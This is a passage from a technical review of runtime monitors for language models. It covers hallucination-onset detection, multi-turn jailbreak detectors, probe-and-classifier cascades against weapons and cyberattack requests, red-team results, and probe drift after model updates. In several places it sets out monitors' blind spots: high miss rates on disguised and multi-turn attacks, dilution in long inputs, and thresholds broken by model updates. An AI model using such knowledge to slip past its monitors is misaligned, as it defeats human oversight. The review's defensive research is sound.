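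Both theorems assume independent observations with known distributions. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe Lai's 1998 extension to dependent observations, which requires the average evidence per observation to settle at a constant after the change. This condition is plausible for a machine that stays broken, but less so for a hallucination that ends after a few words.

### Catching the start of a hallucination

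*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, June 2026) applies this theory to language models most directly. It uses RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses, 943 of which contain at least one passage marked as hallucinated. The task is to detect a response's first hallucinated token as soon as possible, using only the tokens seen so far.

Itkin models the labels as a Markov chain, in which the chance that the next token is hallucinated depends only on whether the current one is. The chance is 0.004 after a faithful token and 0.907 after a hallucinated one. Hallucinations are therefore rare but persistent, with an average length of 1/(1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens. Letting the chance depend on the last four labels instead of one improved the fit by less than 1 percent.

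The detectors read 33 numbers per token. These are statistics of the text, the results of checking whether the source supports it, and the probabilities that the generator gave to its tokens. None are hidden states, so the results do not show how quickly an activation probe would react. Itkin estimates that the 33 numbers supply about 3.5 units of evidence per hallucinated token. For γ = 100, Lorden's formula then gives a floor of

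ln 100 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens

A different way of estimating D gives 1.6. Actual detectors were much slower. The table shows their results at γ = 100, with the delay averaged over the hallucinations they caught.

| Detector | Delay when caught (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a limit on its output | 13.4 | 30% |
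| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network carries information from one token to the next, so it can learn to accumulate evidence by itself. Both versions had delays of 11 to 13 tokens and caught under a third of the onsets. Itkin writes in the summary that every detector caught under a third, but the decision trees caught 40 percent. A fifth detector applied CUSUM directly to the 33 numbers, assuming that each follows its own bell curve. Its delay was about 41 tokens, which shows how much CUSUM depends on a suitable score.

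The delays in the table exclude every hallucination that a detector missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. This is a fairer estimate of how much unsupported text a service's users will read.

An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss, because the detector has already stopped. False alarms can therefore make a detector seem to overlook hallucinations. When Itkin raised γ from 50 to 200, the share of hallucinations caught by the recurrent network with CUSUM rose from 19 to 32 percent, although a stricter limit on false alarms normally reduces detection. The increase probably came from having fewer early false alarms.

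A rule that ignores the text and raises an alarm at random on 1 percent of tokens provides a baseline. If a hallucination begins after 50 tokens and 80 tokens remain, this rule has a 33 percent chance of "catching" it, with an average delay of 34 tokens. The results for logistic regression are close to this. The recurrent networks' shorter delays suggest that they respond to hallucinations, but the share of onsets caught is weak evidence of this because a late false alarm counts as a detection even if the hallucinated passage ended long before.

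### Why the delay exceeds the floor

Itkin broke down the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens. Replacing logistic regression with decision trees saved 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the trees saved another 4.5. Replacing the trees with a recurrent network saved a further 1.9, which could be due to chance. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from scoring each token better, and less than a quarter from adding up the scores.

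The recurrent network with CUSUM still had a delay about nine times the floor. To explain this, Itkin uses a version of Lorden's formula for imperfect scores, which replaces D with the evidence the score provides per token. The network's score provides 0.78 units per token, while D is estimated at 3.5, about 4.5 times as much. With 0.78 in place of D, the formula predicts a delay of ln 100 / 0.78, or 5.9 tokens.

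Itkin attributes the remaining factor of about two between 5.9 and 11.5 to the short time available for detection. Neighbouring scores are strongly correlated (0.94), and stay correlated for about 22 tokens. Standard theory for correlated observations predicts a delay of 126 tokens, but it assumes a detection period much longer than 22 tokens. If the detector doesn't react within about 22 tokens, it usually misses the hallucination, so neither prediction fits.

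The factor of 4.5 is the more convincing part of the explanation because Itkin measured it from the scores. The factor of two is whatever the formula leaves unexplained, and the formula was already inaccurate at γ = 100 in the simple bell-curve example.

Several attempts to improve the score did not shorten the delay. Multiplying all the scores by a constant cannot help, since the limit changes by the same factor. Itkin also had the generator write five more responses to each prompt and measured how much they contradicted the original. This gave the trained detector more information but did not make it react faster, probably because hallucinated tokens differ from faithful ones more in how widely the 33 numbers vary than in their averages. A running sum is best at detecting a difference in averages, which here supplies only 0.40 units of evidence per token.

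Itkin suggests that probes on internal states might provide a clearer shift, which would be needed to raise the alarm in time. At γ = 12,000, which allows one false alarm per hundred replies, a score that provides 0.78 units per token has a predicted delay of 12 tokens even without the extra factor of two, and the average hallucination would be over by then.

Accumulation may also help little if most of the evidence arrives when a fault begins. Itkin cites Snel and colleagues, who could detect the first token of a hallucination with an AUROC of about 0.8, but later tokens with only about 0.5, which is roughly chance. If that pattern holds generally, waiting for more tokens mainly adds noise, and CUSUM would better suit faults that keep producing evidence, such as a sustained false persona.

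Some signs of hallucination may also become clear only after later tokens are generated. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained recurrent networks to label whole responses from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. A network that read the sequence in both directions achieved an F1 score of 0.670, compared with 0.600 for one that read only forwards. A streaming monitor has to wait for later tokens before it can use them, so any gain in accuracy would come with a longer delay.

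### Accumulating over conversation turns

The time step in CUSUM can be longer than a token. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes computing one score per completed interaction and using sequential alarms to detect changes in a deployed system's behaviour, for instance after a model update. Xie warns that successive interactions are not independent, because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers.

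Turns are a natural unit for detecting gradual jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, and some attackers spread theirs over several harmless-looking messages. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply CUSUM to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B as such a conversation develops. At each turn, before the model replies, the monitor does the following:

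1. It reads the hidden state at layer 19 and reduces its 3,584 numbers to 69. Five of these measure directions related to refusal, and the monitor learns the others.
2. A small network converts the 69 numbers into a risk between 0 and 1.
3. The monitor takes the log-odds of this risk, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a sum that resets at zero.
4. If the sum reaches the limit, the monitor raises an alarm. If the sum is only close to the limit, another small network simulates the next three turns, eight times with messages from attacks and eight times with harmless ones. The monitor raises an alarm if the simulated attacks increase the sum much more than the harmless messages do.

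The third step departs from standard CUSUM, in which the expected increment must be negative during a harmless conversation. Subtracting the harmless average makes it zero, so the sum would tend to drift upwards as the conversation goes on. This may matter little in the main dataset, where conversations average about five turns, but it could cause false alarms in longer ones. Subtracting the midpoint between the harmless and harmful averages would avoid the problem.

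Yan and colleagues measure timeliness by the lead, the number of turns between the alarm and the model's first harmful reply. SafeDream's average lead on three datasets was 1.06 to 1.20 turns, with false alarms in 6.6 to 8.0 percent of harmless conversations. The best competing method, which retrains the model to refuse, had leads of 0.31 to 0.55 turns and slightly fewer false alarms. SafeDream reads the hidden state before each reply, so even a lead of zero would be early enough to block the harmful reply.

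The table shows what happened on the main dataset when Yan and colleagues removed parts of the monitor.

| Version | Lead (turns) | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without simulated turns | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |

The simulation clearly helps, since the monitor without it is worse in every column. The evidence for CUSUM is weaker. Without CUSUM, the monitor raised alarms earlier and detected more attacks, but had nearly twice as many false alarms. A higher limit on that monitor might have had a similar effect to adding CUSUM. Comparing the two versions at the same false-positive rate would show whether CUSUM itself helps.

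GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, so a detector could in principle have recognised GPT-4o's style. Shuffling the turns lowered the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633, which suggests that the monitor relies heavily on how a conversation develops. All the results are for one model, and Yan and colleagues caution that the refusal directions have to be found again for each new model.

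### An accurate probe with frequent false alarms

A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every conversation would have the longest possible lead, so a long lead is not always a good sign. A robot experiment shows how a long lead can be misleading even when the probe has a high AUROC. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it 20 times on each of five simulated tasks. It succeeded in 57 of the 100 episodes with normal images, and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

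They trained a linear probe to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure and tested it on the last 15. In failed episodes with the rectangle, the probe at layer 16 separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. When the camera image shifted instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689. The 0.972 result is weak evidence of how the probe would perform in new situations, because the training and test episodes shared the same tasks and starting positions.

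To turn the scores into warnings, Mahato and Ren set a threshold so that 5 percent of steps with normal images exceeded it. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps, and no new warning could begin for the next five. Even with these restrictions, the probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with normal images. Warnings were active for only 2.63 percent of the steps, but this figure makes them look much rarer than they would seem to an operator. These figures imply episodes of about 380 steps, with a warning roughly every 115 steps.

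Some of these warnings may have been correct. Mahato and Ren call the episodes "clean" because the images were normal, but the robot failed in 43 of the original 100. They also set the threshold on the same episodes in which they counted the warnings, so the count could differ in new episodes.

The timing of the warnings in episodes with the rectangle is another reason for doubt. In a test where the robot paused during each warning, warnings came an average of 182 steps before failure, although the probe had been trained to recognise only the last 20. Many were therefore probably false alarms that happened to come before a failure. A higher threshold, or a CUSUM limit set from the number of warnings per successful episode, would produce fewer warnings but would also delay the correct ones. A delay of more than 20 steps would use up the whole period that the probe was trained to recognise.

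## Acting on an alarm: second checks, refusal and recovery

A timely warning is useful only if the response to it leaves the user better off. Responding is the recovery step of the engineers' scheme. Operators of a language model seldom have a spare to switch to, but they can choose among several responses, which differ mainly in how much harm a false alarm causes.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Effect on a real fault |
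|---|---|---|
| Log the case | A little storage | None until someone reads the log |
| Ask a costlier monitor | One extra check | Depends on the second monitor |
| Retrieve evidence and answer again | A search and a short wait | Helps if the model lacked information |
| Generate a new reply | The computing for one reply | Helps if the fault was partly chance |
| Pass the request to a weaker model | A worse answer | Withholds the stronger model's abilities |
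| Refuse, or stop the agent | A lost answer or an unfinished task | Prevents further harm |
| Hand over to a person | Minutes of that person's time | Depends on whether the person recognises the fault |

A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers logging, a second check, retrieval or a new reply, so the designer can set a low threshold and miss few faults. Refusals and handovers do more harm when the alarm is false, so a designer who uses only these must set a high threshold and miss more faults, especially when faults are rare and most alarms are false. A cascade avoids this by sending many cases to a second monitor and refusing or handing over only a few.

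### Two thresholds and a second monitor

The usual cascade sets two thresholds on the probe's score. A reply that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold raises an alarm, and one in between goes to a stronger monitor.

Take the earlier service with a million replies a day, 100 of them faulty. Suppose that the stronger monitor detects 90 percent of faults and flags 1 percent of fault-free replies, and that the probe divides the replies like this:

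| Probe score | Faulty | Fault-free | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | 10 | 949,905 | Clear |
| Between the limits | 60 | 49,895 | Ask the stronger monitor |
| Above the upper limit | 30 | 100 | Alarm |

If the two monitors make independent errors, then

true alarms = 30 + 0.9 × 60 = 84

false alarms = 100 + 0.01 × 49,895 ≈ 600

The stronger monitor runs on only 5 percent of the replies, so the cascade uses about a twentieth of the compute needed to run that monitor on all of them. Alone, the stronger monitor would catch 90 faults but raise about 10,000 false alarms. About one alarm in eight is correct with the cascade, compared with one in 112 without it.

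The calculation fails if both monitors react to the same harmless replies, such as stories about fraud. In the worst case, all of the stronger monitor's 10,000 false alarms fall between the two limits. It then flags 20 percent of the fault-free replies it reads, and the cascade raises about 10,100 false alarms instead of 600. Shared misses matter less, because the cascade has already lost the ten faults that the probe cleared. The cascade catches 90 faults if the stronger monitor would have missed those same ten, and 80 if its ten misses all fall between the limits. A designer should therefore measure the stronger monitor's false-positive rate on the replies that the probe passes to it, rather than on ordinary traffic.

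### A cascade for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues tested this design on prompts to Gemini that ask for help with cyberattacks. The second monitor was another language model instructed to classify the prompt. They scored each system by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.04 percent and their chosen probe 2.64 percent. A cascade that sent about 8 percent of cases to Flash had a lower error than either.

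The two monitors had different weaknesses, which is probably why combining them helped. On prompts built with known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4 percent and Flash 8.7 percent. On prompts that another model had rewritten to disguise the request, the probe missed 42.5 percent and Flash 20.7 percent. The probe flagged 6.7 percent of harmless security questions, and Flash flagged 14.1 percent. Cascades that consulted Flash more often than the best one had higher error, so the probe must have been more reliable than Flash where the probe's score was very high or very low.

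The cost saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can match or beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but they warn that the error bars for most settings overlap. They also used test results to choose the best share of cases to pass on to Flash, which slightly overstates the cascade's performance.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail a cascade that Anthropic built for a live service, to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The researchers replaced it with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt, then added a smaller classifier in front to screen the traffic, and finally used a linear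 probe for the screening.

The probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. One of the two most important changes to its training is smoothing, which averages the probe's total z over 16 consecutive tokens. A single token that scores 8 among tokens scoring 0 raises the average to only 0.5, while a run of 16 tokens that each score 8 raises it to 8. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window because it needs to store only one number.

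The second change deals with labels that apply to a whole conversation. A harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

where z̄_t is the smoothed total and τ is 1. A token with a total of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The probe can score the harmless opening low at almost no penalty, but a single confident mistake in a harmless conversation is costly. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, either change reduced the share of successful attacks, and both together reduced it most.

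When the probe's smoothed score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines both scores:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Unlike in Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe can't raise an alarm alone, and its score still counts toward the decision after the second check. Cunningham and colleagues combined the probe with the second check because the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. They measured this on attempted attacks, so the result suggests that the monitors miss different attacks but doesn't show whether they share false alarms.

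In December 2025, the system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic as a shadow deployment, alongside the live service. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic. Fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. Some of those refusals would have been correct, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05 percent.

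Paid testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system. A finding counted as high-risk if one method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table compares the system with its predecessors and shows compute use relative to the oldest.

| System | Cost | Traffic refused | Attempts | High-risk findings |
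|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 28 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust of the four, but a single finding is little evidence for that ranking. At the previous system's discovery rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 findings on average, and at most one about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would produce at most one about 12 percent of the time. The rules and some of the questions had also changed. The evidence for the eightfold saving over the previous cascade is much stronger, and nothing in the results suggests that the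 saving made the system easier to defeat.

Both cascades target misuse by users, not deception by the model. A text classifier can recognise a dangerous request, but it can't confirm that a model is lying about a hidden goal if the transcript contains no trace of that goal, so it might overrule a correct alarm from the probe. The activation oracle that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried would be a more suitable second stage for deception, because it reads the monitored model's activations.

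### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that check every request. When they block one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead, much as a machine continues in a reduced mode after a fault. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems but does not say whether any of them read activations.

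The fallback reduces the harm from each false alarm but does not eliminate it. Soon after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered the weaker model, as Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, though the question later received a normal answer. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic defends starting with a very broad classifier, arguing that waiting for a precise one would have delayed the whole model. A later cybersecurity classifier blocked a reported way around the safeguards in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged more routine programming.

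The designer must also decide whether to tell the user. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when its safeguards acted against some requests about developing advanced language models. The company argued, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for gaps, and that hiding it allows a narrower safeguard with fewer false alarms. Anthropic then called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallback visible.

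### When interrupting an agent does harm

Interrupting an agent can turn a success into a failure. Gao therefore treats the benefit of an intervention as a separate claim that accurate alarms cannot establish. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when intervening helps. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

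change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d).

They tested this with a text monitor, a small language model that reads an agent's steps and predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or added a warning. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one agent had a failure rate p of 89 percent, with r at 12 percent and d at 56 percent. With those values of r and d, intervention should help if p exceeds 82 percent, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points for this agent. In the full test, the best version gained 2.8 points.

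No version of the intervention helped on questions that require several searches, where the agents succeeded more often. The success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64 percent to between 35 and 39 percent. Almost all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when an agent was often about to give the right answer and abandoned it.

Vasudev and colleagues' figures suggest that a monitor's accuracy matters a great deal for avoiding harm, although they conclude that it matters less than how the agent reacts to being interrupted. They estimate that a perfect monitor, which never interrupted a run that would have succeeded, would have raised MiniMax's success rate to 68 percent. The real monitor's false alarms therefore account for most of the difference between a gain of 4 points and a loss of at least 25. Better accuracy can't raise the gain much further, because the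 agents recover from few of their failures. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have reached 75 percent. That figure also assumes a perfect judge, but a second attempt at least leaves the first one intact.

### A signal that detects but does not correct

Steering may be a more direct remedy. If a probe finds that activations move in one direction when a model hallucinates, pushing them back might restore the right answer. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion weights, using 500 trivia questions.

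For each model, they calculated the difference v between the average activations for wrong and right answers. They then changed the residual stream once, just before the first token of the answer and at the layer where the probe worked best:

h′ = h + α·v

They tried six strengths, with α from −3 to 3 standard deviations, and let the model continue. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

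Part of the explanation may be that a direction that separates hallucinations from correct answers doesn't contain the missing fact. If a model never learned a composer's birthplace, steering it along that direction can't supply the birthplace. Steering might make the model output "I don't know", but Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as corrections.

Even so, a rate of exactly zero is surprising. The seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers, so testing six strengths on each answer makes over 14,000 attempts, and a random disturbance should occasionally make a nearly correct answer correct. The rate also stayed at zero when the models sampled their tokens randomly, which by itself should correct a few answers. The intervention may have been too weak to change the answers, or strong enough to break them. Counting how many answers changed at all would help distinguish these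 two explanations.

Other experiments support a weaker conclusion, that a direction that detects a behaviour well may control it poorly. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the best direction for detecting a behaviour and the best direction for controlling it. The angle was close to 0 degrees for answer format but about 83 degrees for made-up answers about things that don't exist. At 83 degrees, only 12 percent of a push along the detecting direction acts along the controlling direction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition, but steering with the average of several probes worked.

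The effect on the model also depends on the type of intervention. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, found that steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but replacing one example's hidden state with another's changed the model's behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that steering along a direction linked to medical errors did not correct them, but erasing the direction lowered performance by 3.6 points. The model evidently used that information, so failed steering does not prove that a probe has found information the model does not use.

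Steering sometimes works. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), accuracy on questions about common misconceptions was 9.1 points higher with the strongest push in one direction than with the strongest push in the opposite direction, while steering along a random direction had no significant effect. Steering also made Li, Guo and colleagues' agents fabricate less often. A designer who wants to use steering therefore has to test the correction separately from the detector and measure how often it damages answers that were already right.

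### Letting the model reconsider

A probe can instead flag a possible error and leave the correction to the model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. One probe finds factual claims in the text, and a second estimates whether each is a hallucination. When the second probe raises an alarm, the model receives the claim in a separate context and keeps, retracts or corrects it. They trained the model to do this, using further probes to grade its retractions and corrections.

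The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent when it chose the best of 32 proposed responses to each alarm. The probes caught 56 percent of the hallucinations that the trained model produced. Out of every 100, the results were roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 12 |
| Retracted | 20 |
| Caught but handled badly | 24 |
| Missed | 44 |

Direct repairs accounted for only 13 points of the 58-percentage-point improvement. Another 35 came from the model making fewer mistakes in later text once the corrections had been inserted, and 10 came from the training itself. The corrections also made the model slightly more cautious, with about 59 factual claims per reply instead of 64. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the training labels and graded the results, so any systematic errors in its judgement could make the improvement look larger than it was.

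About 15 percent of the alarms flagged claims that Gemini labelled as supported. The system can tolerate this rate because the model can keep a flagged claim, whereas deleting every flagged claim would have removed correct information in each of these cases.

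## Keeping the monitor valid when inputs or the model change

Prasad and colleagues measured their 15 percent share of false alarms on one model and one kind of text, and every other rate in a designer's plan is limited in the same way. Once the monitor is in use, people send longer documents or write in other languages, and the developer eventually replaces the model with a new version. A probe with fixed weights and a fixed threshold may then miss more faults or raise many more false alarms. Its scores look ordinary either way, so the designer has to measure its performance again to detect the change.

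### Residuals and thresholds that allow for model error

Control engineers have a similar problem, because no set of equations describes a machine exactly, and the mismatch changes with speed, load and wear. Puig, Quevedo and colleagues (2002) divide the remedies into active and passive methods. Active methods make the residual insensitive to errors in the equations. With passive methods, the errors still affect the residual, so engineers calculate how large the effect could be and raise the threshold to match.

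Nyberg and Frisk's device with output y = θu is a simple example of the active approach. Its parity relation does not contain θ, so the residual from a healthy device is zero even if the engineer has the wrong value of θ. For more complicated machines, engineers treat the errors in their equations as another disturbance, estimate the directions in which it acts, and decouple the residual from them.

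For the passive approach, let ΔG be the difference between the machine's real response to its controls u and the response that the equations predict. With no fault, disturbance or noise, the residual is

r = H·ΔG·u

where H is the filter that the residual generator applies to the measurements. If the engineer knows that ΔG is never larger than some δ, then

|r| ≤ δ·|H·u|

and the right-hand side can serve as the threshold. Because it depends on u, it rises when the operator works the machine harder. Engineers call this an adaptive threshold.

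A car's engine computer, for example, checks the measured air flow against a predicted flow. If the prediction is never wrong by more than 5 percent, the residual of a healthy sensor can reach 0.5 grams per second at idle, where the flow is 10 grams per second, and 10 grams per second at full load, where the flow is 200. A fixed threshold would have to be 10 grams per second to avoid false alarms at full load, and would then miss a sensor that read 90 percent too high at idle. A threshold of 5 percent of the predicted flow catches any sensor error above roughly 10 percent at either load.

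*Effect of model uncertainty on failure detection* (Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock, 1988) derives the best threshold for detectors of this kind and applies the result to a jet engine. The threshold depends on the bound on the model's errors, the noise, the speed of the detector's filters, and the types of control signal and failure. The inequality that gives this threshold also gives the size of the smallest failure the detector can catch.

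A threshold can also change with the measurements. In *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (2022), the threshold falls as the residual grows, which makes the detector more sensitive once a fault has begun. According to *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026), adaptive thresholds may reduce false alarms where noise and operating conditions vary.

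The designer of a language-model monitor has no δ to put into the formula, but can still let the threshold depend on something measurable, such as the length or language of the input, and calibrate it separately for each group of inputs. The assurance then comes from each group's calibration cases instead of a bound on the model's errors.

### An engine monitor on an unfamiliar drive

The winning entry in a 2025 fault-diagnosis competition shows how badly a monitor of normal behaviour can fail in new conditions. *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the entry, a system that detects and then identifies faults in data from a car engine on a test bed.

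The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses the sensor readings and then reconstructs them, trained on two fault-free drives. A large reconstruction error marked a moment as suspicious, and the system raised an alarm when 80 percent of the last seven seconds were suspicious. To isolate the fault, four small networks each estimated one signal from others, using relationships taken from the engine's equations. A classifier then turned the four residuals into a probability for each fault.

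On the competition's own data, the detector detected 87 percent of the faulty moments with no false alarms. The organisers then tested the system on city driving, which was new to it. The detector raised a false alarm for 91.3 percent of the fault-free data, and its average false-alarm rate, including the fault-free parts of faulty drives, was 52.6 percent. The isolation stage degraded less, giving the correct fault an average probability of 66.2 percent, compared with 77.6 percent for the same kinds of fault in the original data.

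The figure is 91.3 percent partly because the alarm, once it starts, stays on until the end of the drive, so one unusual stretch early on is enough to make nearly the whole drive a false alarm. But the autoencoder also did not recognise city driving as normal, or seven suspicious seconds would not have come so early.

Both stages learned normal behaviour from the same two drives, so a difference in fault-free training data cannot explain why one transferred better. A more likely reason is that the autoencoder learned which combinations of readings occur on those drives, while the isolation networks learned how one reading depends on others, which changes less with driving style. The comparison is imperfect because the isolation stage also learned from labelled faults and Coursey and colleagues did not test its residuals as a detector in the city. The isolation stage also transferred unevenly,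 and for faults in the intake pressure sensor, the average probability it assigned to the correct answer fell from about 73 to 50 percent.

Coursey and colleagues suggest training the autoencoder further on city driving, but point out that the next new condition would cause the same problem. They also propose a detector that keeps learning from data assumed to be normal. This would reduce false alarms, but the detector could learn to treat a slowly growing fault as normal.

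### Short signals in very long inputs

Researchers have measured length more carefully than most other changes in language model inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for cyberattack requests on short prompts and chose the thresholds on short prompts only. They tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, which they made by surrounding a short request with the contents of several code repositories.

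| How the probe combines tokens | False positives on long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Hard maximum | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Trained with windows, used with a hard maximum | 1.9% | 1.7% |

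Averaging fails because it divides a fixed amount of evidence by a growing number of tokens. In the earlier example of a ten-token lie, the average would fall from 0.05 at 1,000 tokens to 0.00005 at a million. With attention, whose softmax weights add up to 1, the lie's share of the weight would fall from 36 percent to 0.05 percent.

In Kramár and colleagues' experiment, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts but missed nearly nine in ten attacks. This contradicts their statement that softmax weighting triggers too often on long inputs. A longer prompt could cause false alarms, since it contains more harmless tokens that might receive both a large weight and a high score, but the problem in this experiment was dilution.

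A hard maximum avoids dilution by ignoring every token except the one that scores highest:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

The probe takes each head's highest score across all tokens and adds these scores together. An attack therefore scores the same however much code surrounds it, but in a longer prompt, harmless text has more chances to produce a high score. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 4. About 3 percent of 1,000-token prompts would then contain a token above the threshold, while a million-token prompt would contain about 32 such tokens.

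As a compromise, the windowed probe computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result. A ten-token attack can fill a window, so surrounding text doesn't dilute it, while a single stray token is averaged with nine neighbours. Kramár and colleagues selected this probe for their cascade. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, with 1.2 percent false positives and 1.3 percent missed attacks, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

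An adaptive threshold might also have helped. In the bell-curve example, raising the threshold from 4 to 5.4 for million-token prompts would bring the false-positive rate on those prompts back to 3 percent. The hard-maximum probe missed so few long attacks that it may have been able to use a higher threshold without missing too many, but the published results use one threshold for all lengths.

Other shifts remained unsolved. The selected probe missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed, and flagged 11 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. Disguised requests were harder still, with a 42.5 percent miss rate in the cascade experiment. Kramár and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop attackers who adapt to the probe.

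### Which model updates weaken a probe

Updating a model can change its activations even when the inputs stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion weights, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The updates were mainly quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further, here by adding a small set of new weights.

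After quantisation, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of cases and never ended below 0.70. After fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method, and ended below 0.70 in about 14 percent. Across all updates, large drops were most common for probes that detect personal information (57 percent of cases) and least common for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar but harmless ones (8 percent).

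When Duan retrained probes on the updated activations, the probes typically recovered 98 percent of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal to a different direction rather than erasing it. A designer can correct for this without new labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a matrix A that maps each new activation h back to the old one. The designer then applies the old probe to A·h. In a targeted test, this realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUROC for all 111 weakened probes, and typically nearly all of it.

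These experiments measured how well a probe ranks cases but not how many false alarms it raises when the threshold also stays fixed.

### An unchanged threshold on a changed model

Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts from activations averaged over each prompt, and set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a public successor, keeping the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 test cells.

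The worst case was the step from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-following version, where the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. For a service with a million harmless prompts a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000 a day. Yet the AUROC changed by only 0.0058, and no other cell had a larger change.

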